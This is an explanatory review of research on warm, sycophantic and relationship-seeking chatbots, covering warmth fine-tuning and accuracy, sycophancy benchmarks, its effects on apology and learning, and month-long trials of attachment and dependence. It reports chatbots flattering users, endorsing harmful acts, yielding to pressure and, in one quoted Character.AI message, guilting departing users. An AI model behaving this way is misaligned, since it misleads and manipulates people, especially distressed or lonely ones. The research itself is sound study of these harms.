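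These experiments also measured people's responses to systems they had just started using. The woman with the question about medicines would be putting it to a chatbot that has been asking after her mother for weeks. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests that emotional attachment could make people rely on a model more, even for practical tasks, but leaves this to future research. Regular use could also reduce reliance, because it gives people more chances to catch the chatbot's mistakes.

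## Does training a chatbot to be warm make its answers worse?

Yazan and colleagues had the friendly chatbot and the neutral one make the same claims in their experiment. But when a company trains a model to sound friendlier, the training could also change what the model says.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models to be warmer and compared them with the originals. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives an example. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" and say that it sometimes brings relief.

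### Five models and their warmer versions

The researchers took 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, balanced across types such as factual, technical and creative requests. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style while preserving their exact meaning and factual accuracy, and checked 50 of the rewrites. They then trained two of Meta's Llama models, Mistral-Small, Alibaba's Qwen-32b and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations.

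To measure warmth, they used GPT-2, an early language model, to compare how likely a reply is to follow words such as "My friend said" with how likely it is to follow words such as "The stranger said". Warmth scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested each model after two passes. The score is rough. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) found that it picked the reply people considered more empathetic in only 31% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Empathy isn't quite the same as warmth, though, and human raters in the Oxford study also found the trained models warmer.

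All the models then answered questions in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers, with a check against human marking. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions did worse on all four tests:

| Test | Rise in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical questions, reworded to be about a relative | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinformation and conspiracy claims | 5.4 |
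| Trivia | 4.9 |

Allowing for differences between models and tests, the average rise was 7.43 points.

The researchers also added a personal remark to each question. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the remark expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 when it expressed admiration or deference. Anger, happiness and closeness to the chatbot made no clear difference. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the preprint of the study, reported that sadness "nearly doubled" the gap. The published version puts the increase at 60% because it uses a higher starting figure.

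Another variation added a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." This made the original models less accurate too, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher. When the user also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points. A warm model would therefore be especially likely to give a wrong answer to a distressed person who states a mistaken belief about a parent's illness.

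### What "10 to 30" means

According to the paper's abstract, the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. In their press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), the researchers changed this to "up to 30% less accurate", which is a different claim. If a model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong and its warm version gets 30 wrong, the error rate has risen by 10 percentage points, but the warm version makes 50% more mistakes and gives 12.5% fewer right answers.

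The range isn't typical either, since the average rise on plain questions falls below it, as does the average on each of the four tests. It presumably describes particular models under harder conditions, such as when the user states a false belief. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* uses the right units but applies the range to medical advice and conspiracy claims in general, where the average rises were 8.6 and 5.4 points. The result is best summarized as about seven more wrong answers in every hundred, and about twelve more when the user is sad.

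### Ruling out other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to its style. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics. The warm versions did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model, Llama-8b, scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. General damage could explain some of that model's errors, but probably not those of the other four.

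Training can also weaken a model's safeguards, which might make it more likely to repeat conspiracy theories, but the warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for the original models, and shorter replies contained more errors. Adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.43 points to 6.99.

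In the most informative control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. If the conversations or the training process had caused the errors, the cold models should have become less accurate too. Instead, their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The researchers acknowledge that the cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth. Cold training slightly improved Llama-70b, so part of the gap between its warm and cold versions may be because directness helped.

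Fine-tuning isn't the only way to produce the effect. The researchers also told three original models to be warm in the system prompt, without fine-tuning them. Accuracy tended to fall, though the drops were smaller and less consistent than after training. The largest, 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when users stated false beliefs.

The warm models kept their scores on the knowledge test, so most of them had probably not forgotten the facts. When asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real, one replied that there were "lots of differing opinions out there". That answer reads more like avoiding disagreement than like ignorance, even though the user had not expressed a view. The researchers suggest that models may learn this from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind.

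### Is warmth to blame, or the training?

Shi and colleagues argue that the Oxford team left out an important control, training on the same conversations without changing their tone. They built a larger version of the data set, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the original replies or warm rewrites. Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm rewrites. On common falsehoods, for instance, Llama's accuracy fell by 9 points with either version. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between chatty training conversations and factual tests, rather than warmth.

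This objection is serious for small models, because the Oxford team never trained a cold version of Llama-8b, the one model whose general knowledge suffered. It is less convincing for larger models, because cold training used the same mismatched conversations and did little or no harm. The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of the medical and common-falsehood questions, a format in which the Oxford team had found little change. A model that hedges about the moon landings in conversation may still choose the correct answer from a list.

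Some of the researchers' own results also count against warmth. In a second experiment, they trained three models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. When the tone was warm throughout, accuracy on trivia, common falsehoods and multiple-choice medical questions stayed within 3 points of the original. But on a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, the three models' scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. When the researchers matched the tone to the task, using warmth only for emotional support, two of the models lost 8 and 6 points and the third gained 20. That test has only 125 questions, but all three models did worse with uniform warmth than with matched tone.

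The finding on sadness is less secure. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions and found that accuracy on open-ended medical questions fell in five of six models. The original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering. The warm version's fell only from 53% to 49%. Emotional remarks can therefore lower accuracy even in models that weren't trained to be warm, and warm models aren't always affected more.

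Warmth also worsens some models' answers more than others'. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 small models and found that instructing them to play an agreeable character made some considerably more sycophantic and had little or no effect on others. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the five models in the Oxford study, was among the most affected.

### Can newer models be both warm and candid?

The five models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and the warmth training was crude by the standards of a large developer. It applied one tone to everything, including technical questions, and did not reward accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that more sophisticated training might do better, but they argue that many makers of companion apps will keep using simple fine-tuning like the study's. They add that these makers may train on emotionally charged conversations, which could have a larger effect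 than the varied ones in the study.

Tests on models from 2026 suggest that warmth and candour can improve together, up to a point. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user put pressure on eight models over five messages. An AI judge scored sycophancy separately from how well the model acknowledged what the user had shared. For example, if a user insists that the earth is flat and says that friends have just humiliated them for it, a good reply would reject the claim and still respond to the humiliation.

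With an ordinary system prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. They failed on sycophancy in between 26.2% and 64.4% of the relevant scenarios. The least sycophantic, Grok 4.6, was also by far the coldest. The researchers then tried one prompt that put accuracy first and another that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. These are the failure rates for two of the models:

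| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: acknowledgement | GPT-6-Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6-Astra: acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The balanced prompt reduced sycophancy by about half or more in all four models that received it, without making them colder. The accuracy-first prompt reduced sycophancy further, so some conflict between warmth and candour remains.

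The failure rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers built each scenario in two versions and, when a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept that one. They also tuned the balanced prompt by hand to do well on their own scoring rules. They changed only the models' instructions, so the results don't show what would happen if a company trained GPT-6-Astra to be warmer. The results do show that people who use current models with ordinary instructions can still expect a good deal of undeserved agreement.

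A test that scores only factual errors would miss much of this agreement. In 94% of the failures the judge cited, the model gave in after its first reply, usually because the user persisted.

### What flattery does to the person

The father who snapped at his daughter didn't ask a factual question, but he could still get a bad answer. If the chatbot tells him that anybody would have snapped, he may decide he doesn't need to apologise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of effect in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*.

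Researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, they endorsed the act 47% of the time. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This seems to be the average of 51, 47 and 48, which would make it a gap in percentage points.

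Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then compared sycophantic replies with replies that disapproved of the user's behaviour. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Afterwards, they rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise mend things, on seven-point scales:

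| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one.

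These are large effects for a single reply or a short chat, but some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite rather than from flattery. The experiments had no neutral condition to separate the two, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault. A participant who came away feeling more in the right may have been right, and the disapproving chatbot may have talked others into unnecessary apologies. The imagined disputes don't have this problem, but participants had less at stake in them. The study measured intentions immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show whether participants made up with the other person.

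The first experiment also tested warmth separately from flattery. Half the replies were warm, informal and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like. The style had no detectable effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends, so a cold "you did nothing wrong" worked about as well as a friendly one. The main danger of warmth training may therefore be that it makes a model more likely to side with the user.

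People trusted a reply less when the researchers labelled it as AI-generated, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. Replies had more influence on people who considered the adviser objective, and participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

Agreement can also get in the way of learning. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers" when the rule is really "any number". If the chatbot offers only even numbers as examples, every one will fit, and even a perfectly logical person will grow more confident in the wrong answer. A popular chatbot's default replies had much the same effect as such one-sided evidence, raising people's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025),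 novices took a quiz before and after working on problems with a chatbot, and the less sycophantic version corrected more of their mistaken beliefs.

People nonetheless like being agreed with. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the chatbot more. Their ratings of how likely they were to use it again for similar questions were also about 13% higher, though these reflected only a stated intention after one session.

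Making an already agreeable chatbot more flattering may not gain a company much, however. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective assistant lower than an ordinary one, by 0.78 points out of 5 for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. They rated two deliberately sycophantic assistants about the same as the ordinary one. If these results hold in real products, making a chatbot more objective could annoy customers.

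## Does regular use of a relationship-seeking chatbot create dependence?

Most of the experiments on trust and flattery lasted a single session, but the woman whose mother is ill has been talking to her chatbot for weeks. She might get bored, or she might become emotionally dependent on it, meaning that she feels a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. To find out which is more likely, researchers have to randomly assign people to different chatbots and then follow them over time. Two teams have run such experiments, each lasting four weeks.

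The most relevant trial is by Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They found that relationship-seeking chatbots left people somewhat more attached than distant ones did, even as people found them less appealing over time, and made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health. It is less clear whether that attachment amounts to dependence.

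### Setting the dose

The researchers needed a chatbot whose relationship-seeking they could adjust in small steps, and which would keep its setting when users asked it to change. When a simulated user made a request like "act more like a tool", chatbots that followed written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The team therefore used a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken one trait by a set amount. With the vector, the same requests shifted the chatbot by less than a quarter of a point.

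Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length. The researchers multiply the vector v by a dose λ (lambda) and add the result to one layer's activations A, so the next layer receives A + λv instead of A. At a dose of +1 they add one copy of the vector, at −1 they subtract one, and at 0 the model behaves as usual.

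The researchers trained the vector on 15,896 pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more probable and relationship-avoiding ones less probable, and subtracting it did the reverse. The model itself, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, stayed the same. The study counted humour as relationship-seeking, along with the usual claims of feeling and interest in the user.

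In a preliminary study, 297 people found the chatbot steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose and about equally coherent throughout. Its scores on most standard tests of ability hardly changed between doses of −1 and +1, but sycophancy rose from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The main trials used a narrower range, but the chatbot still agreed with users more at higher doses, so the trials can't separate the effects of relationship-seeking from those of flattery.

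### A month of conversations

The larger trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census by age, gender and race. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1). They also randomized whether the conversations covered personal and emotional matters or debates about British policy, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

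Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They rated it after each conversation and answered questions about attachment every Friday. About 400 people received each dose. Of those who started, 91% completed the study, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered further questions a month later. Both trials assigned doses at random, but people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other. Comparing a month of use with a single session therefore gives weaker evidence than comparing doses, which is experimental.

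The main analysis set the two positive doses against the two negative ones. The table shows how much higher the relationship-seeking versions scored over the month, on scales from 0 to 100:

| What participants rated | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (no detectable difference) |
| Feeling understood by it and connected to it | +10.34 |
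| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Relying on it | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |

These gaps are between a chatbot made friendlier than usual and one made colder than usual. They would probably be smaller if the friendlier chatbot were compared with an ordinary one.

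A month with the relationship-seeking versions also raised people's ratings of AI assistants in general, by 11 points for how conscious they seem and about 5 points for whether they really are conscious and have feelings. Most people still thought that AI assistants are not conscious and don't have feelings. In the single-session trial, making the chatbot more relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on whether people thought AI is really conscious.

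### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", how much people enjoy something, from "wanting", how strongly they are driven to seek it. The two usually go together, as when people return to cafés they enjoy, but they can separate, as when a gambler keeps going back to a machine that no longer gives him any pleasure. Kirk and colleagues looked for an early, mild form of this separation.

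As expected, the gap in liking shrank with use. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so about half of the narrowing came from people warming to a chatbot they had at first found less engaging.

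The main measure of wanting was agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The 6.04-point gap in the table is an average over the month. Sadness grew by 1.92 points a week across all doses, and a little faster at higher doses (p = 0.045). Together, these figures imply a gap of roughly 5 points after the first week and 7 after the fourth.

Most of the growth came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. Some may have been sad to lose the routine or the pay, but that can't easily explain the gap between doses, because everyone lost both. A better objection is that sadness at an ending is a loose measure of wanting, since people can be sad that a holiday is over without craving another one.

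The question about future companionship comes closer to measuring wanting. The 5.83-point difference adjusts for people's answers before the trial, and it appeared only with repeated use. A month after a single session, the dose made a difference of just 1.29 points, which chance could easily produce. Emotional conversations also raised the intention to seek future companionship, by 7.5 points over policy debates. They raised reliance by 8.6 points, three times as much as the chatbot's manner did. The reliance result is partly due to the measure, which asked whether people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, since people who had spent the week debating policy had less reason to wish for that.

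In many good marriages, too, novelty fades while attachment grows. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that people in a good relationship feel increasingly understood, whereas in the trial that feeling fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster at higher doses. Their reply is reasonable, but people still felt more understood by the relationship-seeking versions on average, and the trial lasted a month, which is short for a friendship.

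Their other reason for concern is that they detected no benefit from the attachment. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social ties before and after the month, and the researchers combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The relationship-seeking versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make more than a small average effect unlikely, whether good or bad. They don't show that chatbots in general leave health unchanged, because both groups used one. Relationship-seeking chatbots lifted people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 points, but this effect too shrank over the month.

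People who talked about emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed benefit more than a direct harm, although people weren't randomly assigned to the two trials.

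### Why more is not always stronger

Engagement, attachment, the sense of friendship and the wish for future companionship all peaked at +0.5 and were lower at +1, whereas drugs generally create more dependence at higher doses. The drop at +1 may be because a chatbot that gushes and claims to have had a childhood puts people off. The researchers compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel with robots that look almost human.

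Because the trial tested only five doses, the dose at which attachment peaks is known only approximately. On a scale scored by GPT-4.1, the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of about 0.28. If models keep becoming more relationship-seeking, as they did from 2023 to 2025, they will reach the point of greatest attachment before they become so relationship-seeking that people are put off.

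The researchers also looked for evidence of attachment that didn't rely on ratings. At the end of each trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. After the month of conversations, 44% said goodbye. They had reported an average sadness of 65.6 points, compared with 35.9 for the rest.

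Goodbyes followed the dose less closely. The goodbye rate peaked at +0.5 but was also raised at −1, so the relationship-seeking versions as a group didn't differ clearly from the relationship-avoiding ones. After saying goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% of people felt more negative towards it, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other doses.

Some of these goodbyes were surely politeness, because more than a quarter of people in the single-session trial also said goodbye, to a chatbot they had only just met. That share can be estimated from the odds of saying goodbye (the number of people who did divided by the number who didn't), which were 2.02 times as high after a month as after one session. If 44% said goodbye after a month, the odds were 44 to 56, or 0.79. Dividing by 2.02 gives odds of 0.39 after one session, which corresponds to about 28% of people. People were therefore about 1.6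 times as likely to say goodbye after a month, not "twice as likely", as Kirk and colleagues describe it.

### One more person in 23

Averages can hide a minority who fare badly. For each participant, the researchers estimated whether liking rose or fell over the month, and did the same for sadness at the end of the week:

| | Sadness rose | Sadness fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
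| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They call the combination of falling liking and rising sadness the dependency profile. The relationship-seeking versions multiplied the odds of this profile by 1.28. To turn an odds ratio into a number of people, one needs to know how common the profile was to begin with. Since 23.0% of all participants had it, the rates that fit are about 20.7% with the relationship-avoiding versions and 25.0% with the relationship-seeking ones. The calculation runs as follows:

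1. With a relationship-avoiding chatbot, the odds are 20.7 to 79.3, or 0.261.
2. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.334 with a relationship-seeking chatbot.
3. Dividing 0.334 by 1.334 turns these odds back into a probability, 0.250.
4. The difference between 0.250 and 0.207 is 0.043, and 1 divided by 0.043 is about 23.

Epidemiologists call this last figure the number needed to harm. For every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more will have the profile. Nearly six of the 23 would have it, compared with nearly five if they had used a relationship-avoiding chatbot, so the figure does not mean that one in 23 users becomes dependent.

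Emotional conversations had almost the same effect as a relationship-seeking manner, again with one extra person in 23. Combining the two was the closest the trial came to a companion app. Compared with policy debates with a relationship-avoiding chatbot, the combination raised the rate from about 18% to about 27%, an odds ratio of 1.70, or one extra person in 11.

"Dependency" is too strong a word for what the profile shows. By this standard, nearly a fifth of the people who spent a month debating policy with a deliberately distant chatbot showed signs of dependency. The sorting depends on the direction of two trends, so someone whose liking fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly could qualify. The tests were also one-sided, looking only for an increase. The result for the relationship-seeking manner alone was p = 0.025, which would be right at the usual threshold of 0.05 in a two-sided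 test. The evidence for the combined result is stronger (p = 0.002).

The trial also couldn't observe the behaviour that worries people most, such as staying up until three in the morning with the chatbot or trying to stop and failing, because the researchers paid participants to talk for a few minutes on set days. It does establish that a chatbot's manner can cause small increases in attachment and in the wish for more AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues think these results may be closer to a habit that crowds out better uses of time than to drug addiction.

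### The MIT and OpenAI trial

A second team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly gave each person text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also assigned personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. A personal prompt might ask for help reflecting on what one is grateful for, and a non-personal one might ask how historical events shaped modern technology.

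The team measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences). Emotional dependence was low from the start, averaging 1.45 on a 1-to-5 scale after the first week.

According to the March 2025 version of the paper, people with either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use at the end of the month than people with text, after the researchers controlled for time spent with the chatbot. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than freely chosen ones. The differences were small, but the voice results seem to contradict the idea that more human-like chatbots create more dependence, since a voice is one of the most human-like features a chatbot can have.

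Controlling for time removes part of the effect the analysis is supposed to measure, because the assigned version affected how long people talked. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. If an engaging voice makes people stay longer, and staying longer makes them more dependent, a comparison of people who talked for equally long leaves out that harm.

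Such an analysis also compares different kinds of people. Six minutes a day was about average with the engaging voice but high for text, so the text users who reached it were probably unusually keen. If keen users become more dependent whatever they use, text will look worse than voice even when the two have identical effects. Random assignment protects against this problem only if the researchers compare everyone in one group with everyone in another. The March figures are a weak basis for preferring voice to text, and the team has since revised the paper (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*).

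In some respects, the text chatbot was at least as human-like as the voice ones. Using automated classifiers, Fang and colleagues found that 47% of its messages were empathetic on average, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. It also disclosed about as much about itself as its users did about themselves. If text did produce more dependence, its warmer content could be the reason, which would be consistent with the steering-vector trial.

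### Heavy users and lonely users

People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people, and showed more dependence and problematic use. This held across all the voices and conversation topics. But people chose how much to use it, and the reasons some chose heavy use may also explain their loneliness.

Loneliness may itself lead to heavier use, since a lonely person has more empty evenings to fill. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but it can't account for someone whose relationship ended in the second week and who then both felt lonelier and used the chatbot more. Illness or unemployment could have the same effect. Heavy use may well cause some loneliness too, but this trial can't measure how much.

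Longer studies have the same difficulty. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that this companionship may make them lonelier over time. Following the same people for a year shows which came first better than a single survey could, but it doesn't rule out a third cause, such as a move to a new city, that keeps increasing both loneliness and chatbot use.

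The MIT and OpenAI trial had no group that went without a chatbot. Across the whole sample, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. The researchers point out that holidays or the season could have produced both changes, so the results don't establish that ChatGPT relieved loneliness or replaced company. Without a control group over the same period, the trial allows comparisons between kinds of chatbot but doesn't show whether using any of them is better than using none. The steering-vector trials have the same gap, which their single-session group only partly fills.

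Many people also dropped out. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, report that the trial recruited 2,539 people, so fewer than four in ten met its completion requirements. People who found daily conversation with a chatbot tedious or upsetting may be missing from the results.

### What ordinary ChatGPT users do

Phang and colleagues mainly wanted to study people who were using ChatGPT by choice. OpenAI ran classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, without staff reading them, to look for signs such as seeking support, expressing affection or using pet names. The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day.

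Even among some 6,000 power users, most showed a given sign rarely or never, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most power users stayed the same or became less emotional with the chatbot, while a small number became more emotional. In a survey with 4,076 replies, only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend.

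If emotional use is concentrated in a few people, a trial's average over a thousand volunteers may reveal little about them. A trial could show no effect on average health even if one participant in 200 was seriously harmed. The study of users' conversations can't show whether the chatbot made that small group more emotional, because it had no information about what else was happening in their lives. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in the answer, although outsiders could hardly have examined its users' conversations on this scale without its help.

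In a separate sample of nearly 400,000 ordinary conversations, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. In the trial, where the researchers assigned people to voice or text, text conversations were more emotional. The most likely explanation is that people who want to talk about their feelings tend to choose voice. Looking only at ordinary conversations could therefore mislead someone into thinking that voice makes people emotional.

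### Attachment, addiction or neither

Researchers also disagree about what to call the bond. De Freitas, whose team studied companion apps' replies to goodbyes, thinks psychology already has the right theory. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises his working paper of May 2026, which applies attachment theory, an account of how people bond with those who care for them. The theory has four markers of attachment, and the steering-vector trial bears on some of them:

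| Marker | Meaning | Evidence from the steering-vector trial |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity maintenance | Wanting to stay close | More interest in future AI companionship, though not with that chatbot in particular |
| Separation distress | Distress when the other is unavailable | More sadness when the week's conversations ended |
| Safe haven | Seeking comfort under stress | Slightly more reliance, which included wishing to discuss problems |
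| Secure base | Feeling safe enough to explore the world | None |

De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four. Some of his evidence is thin, such as a study of 14 Replika users who fitted conversations into their lunch breaks or bedtime routines. In another study, Replika users rated their companion closer than anyone except a family member, whereas users of a general assistant rated it less close than their human relationships. People who keep using Replika are those for whom the bond worked, so neither study shows how the app would affect a newcomer. He calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, steadily affirming and unlikely to reject anyone.

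De Freitas's more original point is that companions also trigger the urge to give care. Because companions behave as if they had feelings, users can come to feel responsible for them. This would explain why the student who complained about studying ended up asking his companion what was worrying it, which is hard to explain by the comfort users receive alone. De Freitas doesn't regard attachment as harmful in itself. He distinguishes secure attachment from a dysfunctional kind that causes anxiety, for example when an update abruptly changes how a companion behaves.

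Reviews of the field are more cautious, mainly because studies often don't measure what they claim to. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI, of which only three measured it as an emotional bond. The other five used frameworks from addiction research even though they were looking at attachment.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that many dependence questionnaires are adapted from older scales for smartphone or social media addiction and may confuse emotional with practical dependence. A programmer who can't work when ChatGPT is down and a widower who can't sleep without talking to his companion chatbot could both score highly for "withdrawal". Other scales measure how close users feel to a chatbot but don't measure dependence.

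The underlying studies are also weak. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) rates 16 of 22 empirical records as lower-leverage evidence and six as moderate. Yan selected and rated the records alone, so other reviewers might have reached different results. In *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, the psychiatrist Vasiliu (2026) accepts that emotional attachment and anthropomorphism may contribute to compulsive use in vulnerable people, but does not treat such use as an established diagnosis.

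Some users are sure they are addicted. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries and found users describing conflict with the rest of their lives and relapse after trying to quit, both of which appear in standard accounts of behavioural addiction. They also quote a message in which Character.AI warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

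Shen and colleagues present this as evidence that chatbot addiction exists, disputing critics who see too little proof that people's lives are impaired. The posts provide some of that proof, since some people evidently feel unable to stop. But the team found the posts by searching for words such as "addiction", so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, and nobody examined the writers. Only one of the three types of addiction the team describes centres on companionship. The other two involve escaping into role-play and endlessly pursuing questions, so a person might be addicted to a chatbot without feeling any bond with it.

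People who call themselves dependent on chatbots may also mean that they rely on them to get things done. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who described themselves as dependent did not score as dependent on existing scales. They talked about using chatbots constantly, saving effort and handing over tasks, and some felt their own abilities were fading. They typically gave a 2 out of 5 when asked whether they used chatbots to manage their feelings. A chatbot's warm manner may have little to do with this kind of over-reliance.

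None of this rules out real attachment to chatbots. Measuring separation distress can't distinguish attachment from addiction, because it is both a marker of attachment and a form of withdrawal. A study would have to find that people lose control over their use and continue despite harm to show addiction, or that they bond with one particular chatbot to show attachment. Someone who craves the experience should accept any companion that provides it, while someone who is attached wants their own back. Neither four-week trial tested this by offering participants a substitute.

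## Who is helped and who is harmed?

Neither four-week trial had a group that went without a chatbot. Other experiments have included people who spent the time alone, watching videos or playing word games, and some of these found that using a chatbot helped, at least for an evening.

### Relief from loneliness

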